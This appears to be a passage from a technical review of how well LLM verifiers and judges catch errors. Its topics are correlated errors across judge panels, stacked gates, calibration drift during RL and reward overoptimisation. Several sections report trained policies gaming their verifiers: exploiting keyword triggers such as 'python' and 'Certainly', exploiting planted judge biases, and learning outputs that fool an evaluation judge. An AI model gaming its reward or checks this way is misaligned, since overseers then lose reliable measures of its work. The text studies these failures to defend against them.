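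On multiple-choice questions, a verifier that checks an answer by comparing it with its own can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is 0. If wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them, so its TNR is 0.5. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of TPR and TNR, is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why verifiers scored below 0.5 on the hardest reasoning problems.

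On hard mathematical problems, which the 15 models solved 10% to 30% of the time on average, balanced accuracy levelled off near 0.65 as the verifiers became more capable. In one hard group, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they were almost equally good at verifying them. Stronger verifiers might still exceed 0.65 on such problems, because even the best model tested failed to solve many of them. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with the ability to solve them. But being able to solve a problem wasn't enough to ensure accurate verification. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1.

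### How verifying can still be easier than solving

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

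On all but a few problems, when the three models checked their own solutions, they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model that writes the solutions.

The comparison sets a low bar, however. A verifier that accepts every step judges exactly as many steps correctly as the policy wrote correctly. To beat that, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. With a as the share of correct steps,

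share judged correctly − a = (1 − a)·TNR − a·(1 − TPR)

Even a very lenient verifier can pass this test. Pandit and colleagues report each verifier's balanced accuracy A and the harmonic mean F of its TPR and TNR, so the two rates are A ± √(A² − A·F). For a lenient verifier, the TPR is the higher of the two. The table gives these rates for four of the 29 verifiers, each judging steps from all three policies.

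| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 0.79 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.97 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.98 | 0.10 | 61% |

Llama-3.3-70B misses 90% of the wrong steps but still judges 61% of all steps correctly, more than the 58% it would get by accepting every step. With a more accurate policy, accepting everything would score higher than the verifier. In the screening example, where the base accuracy is 90% and the TNR is 0.17, the verifier judges only 87.2% of the outputs correctly.

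The two studies are compatible because Pandit and colleagues compared a model's judgments with its own solutions, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared the same verifier's performance on different policies' errors. *Hard2Verify* also shows the effect of a strong policy. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three policies, were easiest for all three verifiers in that part of the study to catch.

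Verifiers miss some proof errors because an unjustified step sounds justified. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and handled only one. Experts caught both gaps, but the open-weight verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps.

Verifiers improved more from extra reasoning than from majority voting. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high increased the harmonic mean of its true positive and true negative rates from 59.7% to 70.9%. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort runs made almost no difference. The best verifier, GPT-5, reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole solutions, so a capable verifier can catch many errors even in frontier models' proofs.

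### Mistakes that the policy and verifier share

A verifier that solves problems the way the policy does is likely to find the policy's mistakes convincing. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 models from seven families and nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to factual questions. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The measure was

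verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the screening example, where solver accuracy (the policy's base accuracy) is 90%, precision is 7.7 percentage points higher than solver accuracy with a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.80, but only 1.2 points higher with a TNR of 0.17.

Models gained least from verifying their own answers, and usually most from verifying those of another model family. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, a verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, as measured by a model that compares the meaning of texts.

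This could be partly because strong models already check their work. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of their solutions, and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Errors left in a Qwen3 solution have often survived a check by the same model, so a second check would find fewer errors.

Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on factual knowledge. A filled-in Sudoku grid is easy to check against the rules, but someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't tell whether an answer about it is right. For factual questions, a verifier therefore needs to know things that the policy doesn't.

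The advantage of using a verifier from another model family is partly an artefact of the comparison. When a strong model verifies other families, its results are averaged over many weaker policies. Weaker policies leave more room for improvement, because the gain can't exceed the policy's error rate, and their errors are easier to detect.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, controlled for this in a study of six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate three effects: how lenient each verifier was, how convincing each model's errors were, and whether the verifier had made the error itself. All six verifiers had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer if it was their own, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. A verifier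 that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would therefore accept 78% to 93% of its own.

Hiding the policy's answer from the verifier doesn't solve the problem. Models that answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question. They had the model find a visible difference between its first answer and an alternative, then look for that feature without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

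The bias in these experiments, where models judged their own errors, can remain when the verifier is a different but similar model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges were more generous to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

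### How many independent votes a panel provides

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much developers gain from the common practice of adding verifiers to catch errors that one verifier misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. At that rate, a verifier that solves the question and compares answers would accept 60% of the policy's errors on questions that the verifier also gets wrong.

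More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The standard way to express how much a panel loses through shared errors is its number of effective votes. Suppose k judges have equal error rates, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for k independent judges. The panel is therefore as informative, in terms of variance, as a smaller number of independent judges:

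effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes

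With the same correlation ρ, five judges provide 1.95 effective votes and 100 provide 2.52. The maximum is 1/ρ, or 2.56, regardless of the number of judges. Adding judges therefore increases the cost proportionally while providing little more evidence.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but a developer needs labelled examples to know which member is best. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors are reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

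*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge picked the better of two responses, and the table shows how often its picks matched the reference labels on 400 pairs.

| Panel | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0.933 |
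| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 0.900 |
| Five small open-weight models | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 0.705 |
| All eleven | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 0.915 |

Frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, so adding the five weaker models doubled the number of effective votes. However, effective votes measure only independence, and the panel of eleven was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone on these pairs, although it did better on a second dataset (0.713 against 0.680). A simple majority counts weak and strong judges equally. The weak judges' votes might be more useful as extra inputs to a model fitted on labelled outputs.

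Wrong reference labels could produce much of this pattern. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that two judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs. Each judge then disagrees with the labels on 7.7% of the pairs. Their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.46, close to the observed 0.42, because both judges usually disagree with the label when it is wrong. If one judge instead makes independent mistakes on a third of the pairs, the correlation is only 0.09, close to the observed 0.07.

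Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this for a panel of the weaker judges, which make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels change little. Before concluding that frontier models share so many blind spots, someone would need to recheck the labels on the pairs where all of those models disagreed with the label.

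### Why stacked verifiers reach a ceiling

Another way to combine verifiers is to accept an output only if all of them do, as with the eight proof reviews described earlier. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses such a cascade and calls each check a gate. If each gate independently let through 30% of wrong outputs, two gates would let through 9% and three would let through 2.7%. But the errors that pass the first gate tend to be more convincing, so they are harder for the second gate to catch.

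Suppose 10 of 100 wrong outputs contain an error that no gate can detect, while each of the other 90 has a 2/9 chance of passing any gate. The first gate still lets through 30 on average, but the later gates catch far fewer wrong outputs.

| Gates | Wrong outputs accepted, independent gates | Wrong outputs accepted, with 10 invisible errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 11.0 |
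| 5 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

If the gates never reject a correct output, the highest share of accepted outputs that can be correct is

ceiling = a / (a + (1 − a)·b)

where a is the base accuracy and b is the share of wrong outputs that every gate accepts. With b = 0.1, the ceiling is 90.9% for a policy that is right half the time and 98.9% for one that is right 90% of the time. More gates of the same kind can't raise it.

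Even when every error has some chance of being caught, adding gates removes errors slowly. In one of Han's examples, half of the outputs are correct, a gate accepts 30% of wrong outputs on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. After five gates, 4.7% of accepted outputs are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected from independent gates.

False rejections can make extra gates harmful. Han keeps the same wrong outputs but lets each gate accept only 67% of correct outputs on average, with some correct outputs more likely to pass than others. The share of accepted outputs that are correct rises from 69.0% after one gate to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after 20. By then, nearly all the remaining wrong outputs are very convincing, while the gates continue to reject correct ones. Even with five gates, only 18% of correct outputs pass them all, so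 experts reading everything the cascade rejects would have to read the other 82% of correct outputs.

A gate that makes different mistakes, such as one from another model family or one that uses an outside source, can raise the ceiling. The ceiling then depends on the errors that all the gates miss. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The average judge was wrong on 325, so on about one in six of its errors, all eight other judges were wrong too.

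Han tested the theory only on simulated data but also showed how to estimate the correlation from real verdicts. Running the verifier twice on each of a set of the policy's own wrong outputs is enough. Another model's errors are unsuitable because they may be easier to catch. Finding the ceiling takes many more runs. An error that the verifier accepts 97% of the time has an 86% chance of passing five runs, so five runs usually can't distinguish it from an invisible error, which always passes. Its chance of passing 50 runs is 22%.

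## How calibration changes while the policy is trained

The experiments described so far tested verifiers on fixed sets of outputs, but a policy's outputs change during training. A verifier's probabilities can then become miscalibrated for three reasons. The share of correct outputs changes as the policy improves or moves on to harder tasks. The outputs and the errors in them also change. And if the verifier's score affects the reward, training favours outputs that the verifier overrates.

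### When only the base accuracy changes

Suppose a developer calibrates a verifier while the policy is right half the time. Among outputs scored 0.8, there are then four correct ones for every wrong one. Since correct and wrong outputs are equally common overall, a correct output must be four times as likely as a wrong one to get this score. If training changes nothing except how often the policy is right, that factor of four stays the same, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

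odds of being correct = [a / (1 − a)] · [v / (1 − v)]

If a verifier's scores were calibrated at a base accuracy of 50%, the odds that an output is correct at a new base accuracy are the new base odds multiplied by the score's odds. At a base accuracy of 90%, a score of 0.8 gives odds of 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. At 17%, the same score gives odds of 0.205 × 4 = 0.82 to 1, or a probability of 0.45.

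| Score, calibrated at 50% accuracy | True probability at 17% | True probability at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Improvement alone therefore makes a verifier underconfident, and a move to harder tasks makes it overconfident. The errors can be large. For example, a verifier might give 0.8 to 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and 0.2 to the rest. It is perfectly calibrated when the base accuracy is 50%. If the base accuracy rises to 90%, its average score is only 0.64 and its ECE is 0.26, although its AUROC is still 0.80. An expert who then reads the outputs scored 0.2 would expect four in five to be wrong, but fewer than a third are.

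Shifting the verifier's log-odds by a constant, as described earlier for the software verifiers, corrects this. The developer needs only enough fresh labels to estimate the new base accuracy.

### When the outputs change too

The factor of four holds only if the verifier's scores for correct outputs and for wrong outputs are distributed as before. These distributions may change, since verifiers miss more of the errors that stronger policies make. The table continues the example at a base accuracy of 90%. In the last column, the policy has stopped making clumsy mistakes, and the share of its wrong outputs that score 0.8 has risen from 20% to 80%.

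| Of 1,000 outputs, 900 correct | Errors as before | More convincing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs scored 0.8 | 740 | 800 |
| Share of these that are correct | 97% | 90% |
| Outputs scored 0.2 | 260 | 200 |
| Share of these that are correct | 69% | 90% |

With the more convincing errors, the score is unrelated to whether an output is correct. A developer who corrected only for the new base accuracy would take a score of 0.8 to mean a 0.97 probability of correctness, when the true probability is 0.90. Recalibration can't make the score distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, so the verifier has to improve.

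In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a frozen judge agreed less and less with an outside panel as the policy moved away from its starting point. If the policy trains on the judge's score, agreement can decline because the outputs have become unfamiliar to the judge or because the policy has learned what the judge scores highly.

### When training favours overrated outputs

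Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, the best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by an exponential function of its reward. With the verifier's score v as the reward,

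π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(v(y)/β)

A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further from where it started. Suppose the starting policy's outputs fall into three groups: 50% are correct and score 0.8, 49% are wrong and score 0.2, and 1% are wrong but score 0.95. With β = 0.1, training makes the wrong outputs that score 0.95 more common relative to correct ones by a factor of exp(0.15/0.1) ≈ 4.5. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 20.

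| Penalty β | Accuracy | Average score | Overrated errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.51 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 0.78 | 4% | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.81 | 8% | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 71% | 0.84 | 29% | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 0.95 | 97% | 0.00 |

The average score rises with each row of the table, while accuracy rises and then falls sharply. The verifier is underconfident on average at β = 0.1 (average score 0.81, accuracy 0.92) and overconfident at β = 0.05 (0.84 and 0.71). At some β between these values, the average score equals the accuracy, so a developer who compared only these two averages there would find nothing wrong.

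Screening fails earlier than training does. At β = 0.1 the policy is much better than at the start, but 82 of the 84 errors in 1,000 outputs score higher than any correct output. An expert who starts with the lowest scores finds two errors and then has to read 916 correct outputs before reaching the next one. Real scores don't fall into three distinct groups, so the effect will usually be less extreme.

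If the verifier were calibrated on the starting policy's outputs to each task separately, it would stay calibrated however small β became. The factor exp(v/β) in the formula is the same for all outputs to a task with the same score, so the share of correct outputs at that score doesn't change. The harm in the example comes entirely from the outputs scored 0.95, none of which are correct. They are hard to notice in advance because they are only 1% of the starting outputs, and a random sample of 100 labelled outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

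With enough labels, isotonic regression would help by giving 0.98 to all the outputs scored 0.8 or 0.95, so the policy would no longer get a higher reward for the overrated errors. Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the order of the scores, so those errors would still score highest.

Higuchi and colleagues prove that, for a simplified neural reward model, small prediction errors on the starting policy's outputs don't guarantee a good final policy, because the exponential can amplify errors where the reward is high. Lowering β therefore helps only up to a point, and the range of useful β values narrows if the reward model's training relied on an imperfect earlier reward model.

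Using a verifier to select from existing outputs is safer than using it as a training reward, according to *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots. A verifier's errors tend to average out when nothing has searched for outputs with high scores. But a single region of wrongly high scores can ruin a training reward, even if outputs in that region were rare at first.

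### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough preference labels from people would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the labels instead. They trained a series of smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's outputs.

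The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and κ are fitted constants:

- picking the best of n outputs: R = d(α − κd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − κ log d)

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2κ) for picking the best output and at d = exp(α/κ − 1) for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

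Larger proxies had a smaller κ, and in reinforcement learning α hardly depended on proxy size. A better reward model therefore delays the decline but does not prevent it. If α is 1, for example, reducing κ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the highest gold score from 1.8 to 3.1. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

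Two findings were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. The KL penalty acted only as a form of early stopping, since the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this second result could depend on their training settings.

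One reason an output's true value can fall short of a high proxy score is ordinary noise. If the proxy score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high scores partly selects for noise that happened to be positive. When the true value and the noise have equal variances, the true value still rises with the proxy score, but only by half a point on average for each extra point. A developer could recalibrate the scores by shrinking them by half.

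Noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a reward model might learn to score length highly and then reward a policy for absurdly long answers. A recalibration fitted on the old outputs would not reveal this error.

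Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out the role of training data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its start, the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

This result was derived for a simplified model, and it closely fitted tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Once K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving the policy further brings no more true reward. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the best possible gain by 41%. The analysis assumes that the comparisons are chosen before training, so it doesn't cover labels collected on new outputs as the policy changes.

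### How accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Gao and colleagues described the gold score's path without following individual errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) do this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a verifier that accepts or rejects each output and never rejects a correct one. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on automatic checks. If the verifier accepts a share p of outputs and a share q of those are wrong, then

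accuracy = p(1 − q)

If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the average reward increases by a third, but accuracy falls from 54% to 48%.

Moya and colleagues attribute the growth of q to two effects. First, training reinforces accepted errors in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so their growth can lead to further growth. Second, a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may make accepted errors even more likely, or less likely, depending on what the outputs have in common. Neither effect appears in the exponential formula, which keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs with the same score constant. That formula describes the end point of an ideal optimiser, whereas updating a neural network on one output also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

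In the simplest simulation, the outcome depended on the share of accepted outputs that were wrong at the start of training. When it was 10%, reward and accuracy both rose. When it was 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and when it was 50%, accuracy fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The model had already learned from examples that included copied hints, which made this failure easy to produce. The experiment therefore shows how complete the failure can be but doesn't measure how often it happens.

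Moya and colleagues prove that the rewards, outputs and gradients recorded during training would look the same if every accepted output were correct, so no monitor that uses only this record can detect the failure. Outside labels make it detectable. When the researchers checked each accepted output with a probability of one in four and used the results to correct the updates, the model reached 95.2% accuracy.

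### A verifier that stayed close to calibrated

Most experiments with learned rewards don't report calibration on the policy's own outputs during training, but Agnihotri and Kapoor measured it in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B as the policy for 100 steps on mathematical problems. At each step, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, 25,600 in total. The reward was the verifier's probability that the final answer was correct. They also labelled every answer using an answer key, but these labels did not affect the reward.

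The researchers made one run with each of the two verifiers from the earlier Platt scaling example, one with a trained head and one that uses next-token probabilities. They fitted the Platt parameters on answers from four other models and froze the parameters before training began.

| Measured on the policy's own outputs | Trained head | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
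| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average score minus accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The gap between the trained head's average score and accuracy stayed in this narrow range for all 100 steps, and the average score never exceeded the accuracy. By contrast, a policy's own confidence can inflate quickly under similar training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), the average confidence of Qwen3-8B rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

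Training on the verifier's score also raised the policy's accuracy on MATH-500, from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy rewarded by the answer key and 72.8% for one rewarded at random. The policy's answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average. Answers grew just as much in the run with the answer key, so the longer reasoning was probably useful rather than a way to exploit any preference the verifier had for length. The policy trained on next-token probabilities reached 75.5%, and the difference between the two verifiers was within the noise.

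Both verifiers were underconfident, which is consistent with the difference in base accuracy. Only 36% of the answers used for Platt scaling were correct, while the policy was right about twice as often. If nothing else differed, a score of 0.8 fitted at 36% accuracy should be 0.95 at 72%.

However, the steady gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by less than five percentage points. By Bayes' rule, if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of being correct before such a rise, it would mean only an 84% chance afterward. The experiment therefore tested whether calibration carries over to a new policy more than whether it survives a large improvement. The gap is also a difference between two averages, so growing overconfidence on some answers could have cancelled growing underconfidence on others.

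In a separate run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for 50 steps on 1,758 harder problems, which the starting policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The reward again did not use the answer key, but it gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. The verifier's average probability was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct. Its ECE rose to 0.11.

Base accuracy again explains the direction. At a cut-off of 0.5, the verifier accepted 65% of correct answers and 9–10% of wrong ones. At those rates, about 79% of accepted answers would be correct if base accuracy were 36%, and about 58% if it were 17%. But the fall in AUROC to 0.89 can't come from base accuracy, so the answers must also have been harder to judge. The share of wrong answers accepted did not grow during the 50 steps, which suggests that the policy was not learning to fool the verifier. The resulting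 policy scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, a difference too small to be reliable. The researchers recommend recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they did not test this in training.

The results come from a single random seed, one small policy and one subject. The verifier is about 15 times the size of the policy, and small policies tend to make errors that are easy to spot. The researchers' own company, FuturixAI, built the verifier that has the trained head. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.001), so the policy may have stayed close to its starting point more because the run was short than because of the penalty.

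### Runs in which the score left the truth

In longer training runs, the reward has often kept rising while true performance stalled or fell. *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies published up to September 2026, collects such cases.

| Source of the reward | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge, mathematics | 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers | within about 170 steps |
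| Checker that tested only part of a logic task | True score stalled while the reward rose | from about step 250 |
| Majority vote of the policy's own answers | Accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 | within about 260 steps |
| Fine-tuned generative verifier, mathematics | True accuracy fell while the reward rose | near step 450 |
| Judges with eight deliberately planted biases | Policies exploited six of the eight | after 68 to 478 steps |

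Batch size and learning rate differ between experiments, so their step counts are only roughly comparable. Even so, most of the failures appeared after step 100, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's run had ended by then.

The verifier's design may also matter. In the experiment where a policy exploited the generative verifier, a discriminative one resisted exploitation, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's verifier also returns a score without writing anything. But returning only a score does not reliably protect a verifier. When a *process reward model*, which scores the steps of a solution, supplied the reward for whole answers, a small policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Another process reward model resisted deliberate attacks on fixed outputs but still failed in training.

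A stronger judge can delay the problem or move it elsewhere. In training on rubrics for medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge. A strong judge showed no such trend. In another experiment, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the "gold" judge used only for evaluation. A policy may therefore learn to fool a screening verifier that is kept out of the reward, if that verifier shares blind spots with the one that supplies the reward.

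The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematical tasks.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

Only some faulty verifiers ruin training, and the error rate is a poor guide to which ones will. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if its probability depends on something else in the task or output, such as a keyword.

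For a verifier that accepts or rejects, random errors have a simple effect on the average reward. With c = 1 for a correct output and c = 0 for a wrong one,

average reward = (1 − TNR) + J·c, where J = TPR + TNR − 1

The first term is the same for every output, so it disappears when the training method subtracts the group's average, leaving the true signal multiplied by J. For the two verifiers in the screening example, J is 0.75 and 0.12. As long as J is positive, correct outputs still receive higher rewards on average, so the policy learns to produce them, but more slowly. At J = 0 the policy learns nothing, and when J is negative it learns to produce incorrect outputs.

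Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were. But the theory is incomplete. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was still 0.4. In another set of experiments, with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections at the same J.

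Training can make exploitable errors more frequent. Suppose two verifiers each accept 1% of a policy's wrong outputs before training, so both have a TNR of 0.99. The first accepts them at random, while the second accepts any output containing a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of the wrong outputs. With the first verifier, a wrong output gets an average reward of 0.01 whatever the policy writes, so a correct output always has a higher expected reward. With the second, any output containing the phrase gets a reward of 1, whether or not the answer is correct. Once the policy uses the phrase every time, the second verifier's TNR falls to 0, while the first's is still 0.99.

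Egashira and colleagues ran this kind of comparison by adding errors to a perfect checker of arithmetic problems with decimals, then training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with each faulty checker.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random flips, moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower learning, as the policy drops the format |
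| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

The checker that accepted near misses had a false acceptance rate of nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output then received the same reward, so the reward no longer provided a useful training signal, but the policy could still produce nearly correct outputs.

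The keyword "python" lowered accuracy far more than "Certainly" because it changed how the policy solved problems. The policy could simply put "Certainly" in front of its normal working, but with "python" it began writing code and making up the code's output. Training then reinforced that habit instead of arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* reports a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean run.

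The damage grew with how often the policy used the trigger before training and how much reward the trigger added to an output. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small. This fits the results with leaky programming tests, whose errors are systematic but hard to target. These tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on better tests, and false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps.

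A low error rate at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that training will go well. In one of Egashira and colleagues' comparisons, a checker that accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them symmetrically caused only a plateau, despite having a higher error rate. Uneven acceptance presumably rewards the policy for drifting away from the right answer in one direction.

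When a perfect checker replaced the verifier every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

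## Auditing and updating the verifier

A verifier's accuracy can change while the policy trains, so developers have to keep testing it on the policy's current outputs. If the verifier estimates overall correctness, they can reasonably label a fresh sample, compute the verifier's AUROC, and retrain the verifier if the AUROC has dropped. Cieślak and Łubiński show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) that this procedure can do serious damage when the verifier checks only one of several requirements.

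### How a perfect checker can fail an audit

Suppose an output succeeds only if it meets two conditions, F and M, and a verifier scores only F. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, the policy solves arithmetic problems. F requires the answer to appear in a box, and M requires it to be right. Some failures break F, while others satisfy F and fail only on M. Let q be the share of failures that already satisfy F. AUROC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure, so it splits into two parts:

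AUROC = (1 − q)·A_own + q·A_cross

A_own is the chance that the verifier scores a success above a failure that breaks F, which is what the verifier is meant to do. A_cross is the chance that it scores a success above a failure that satisfies F.

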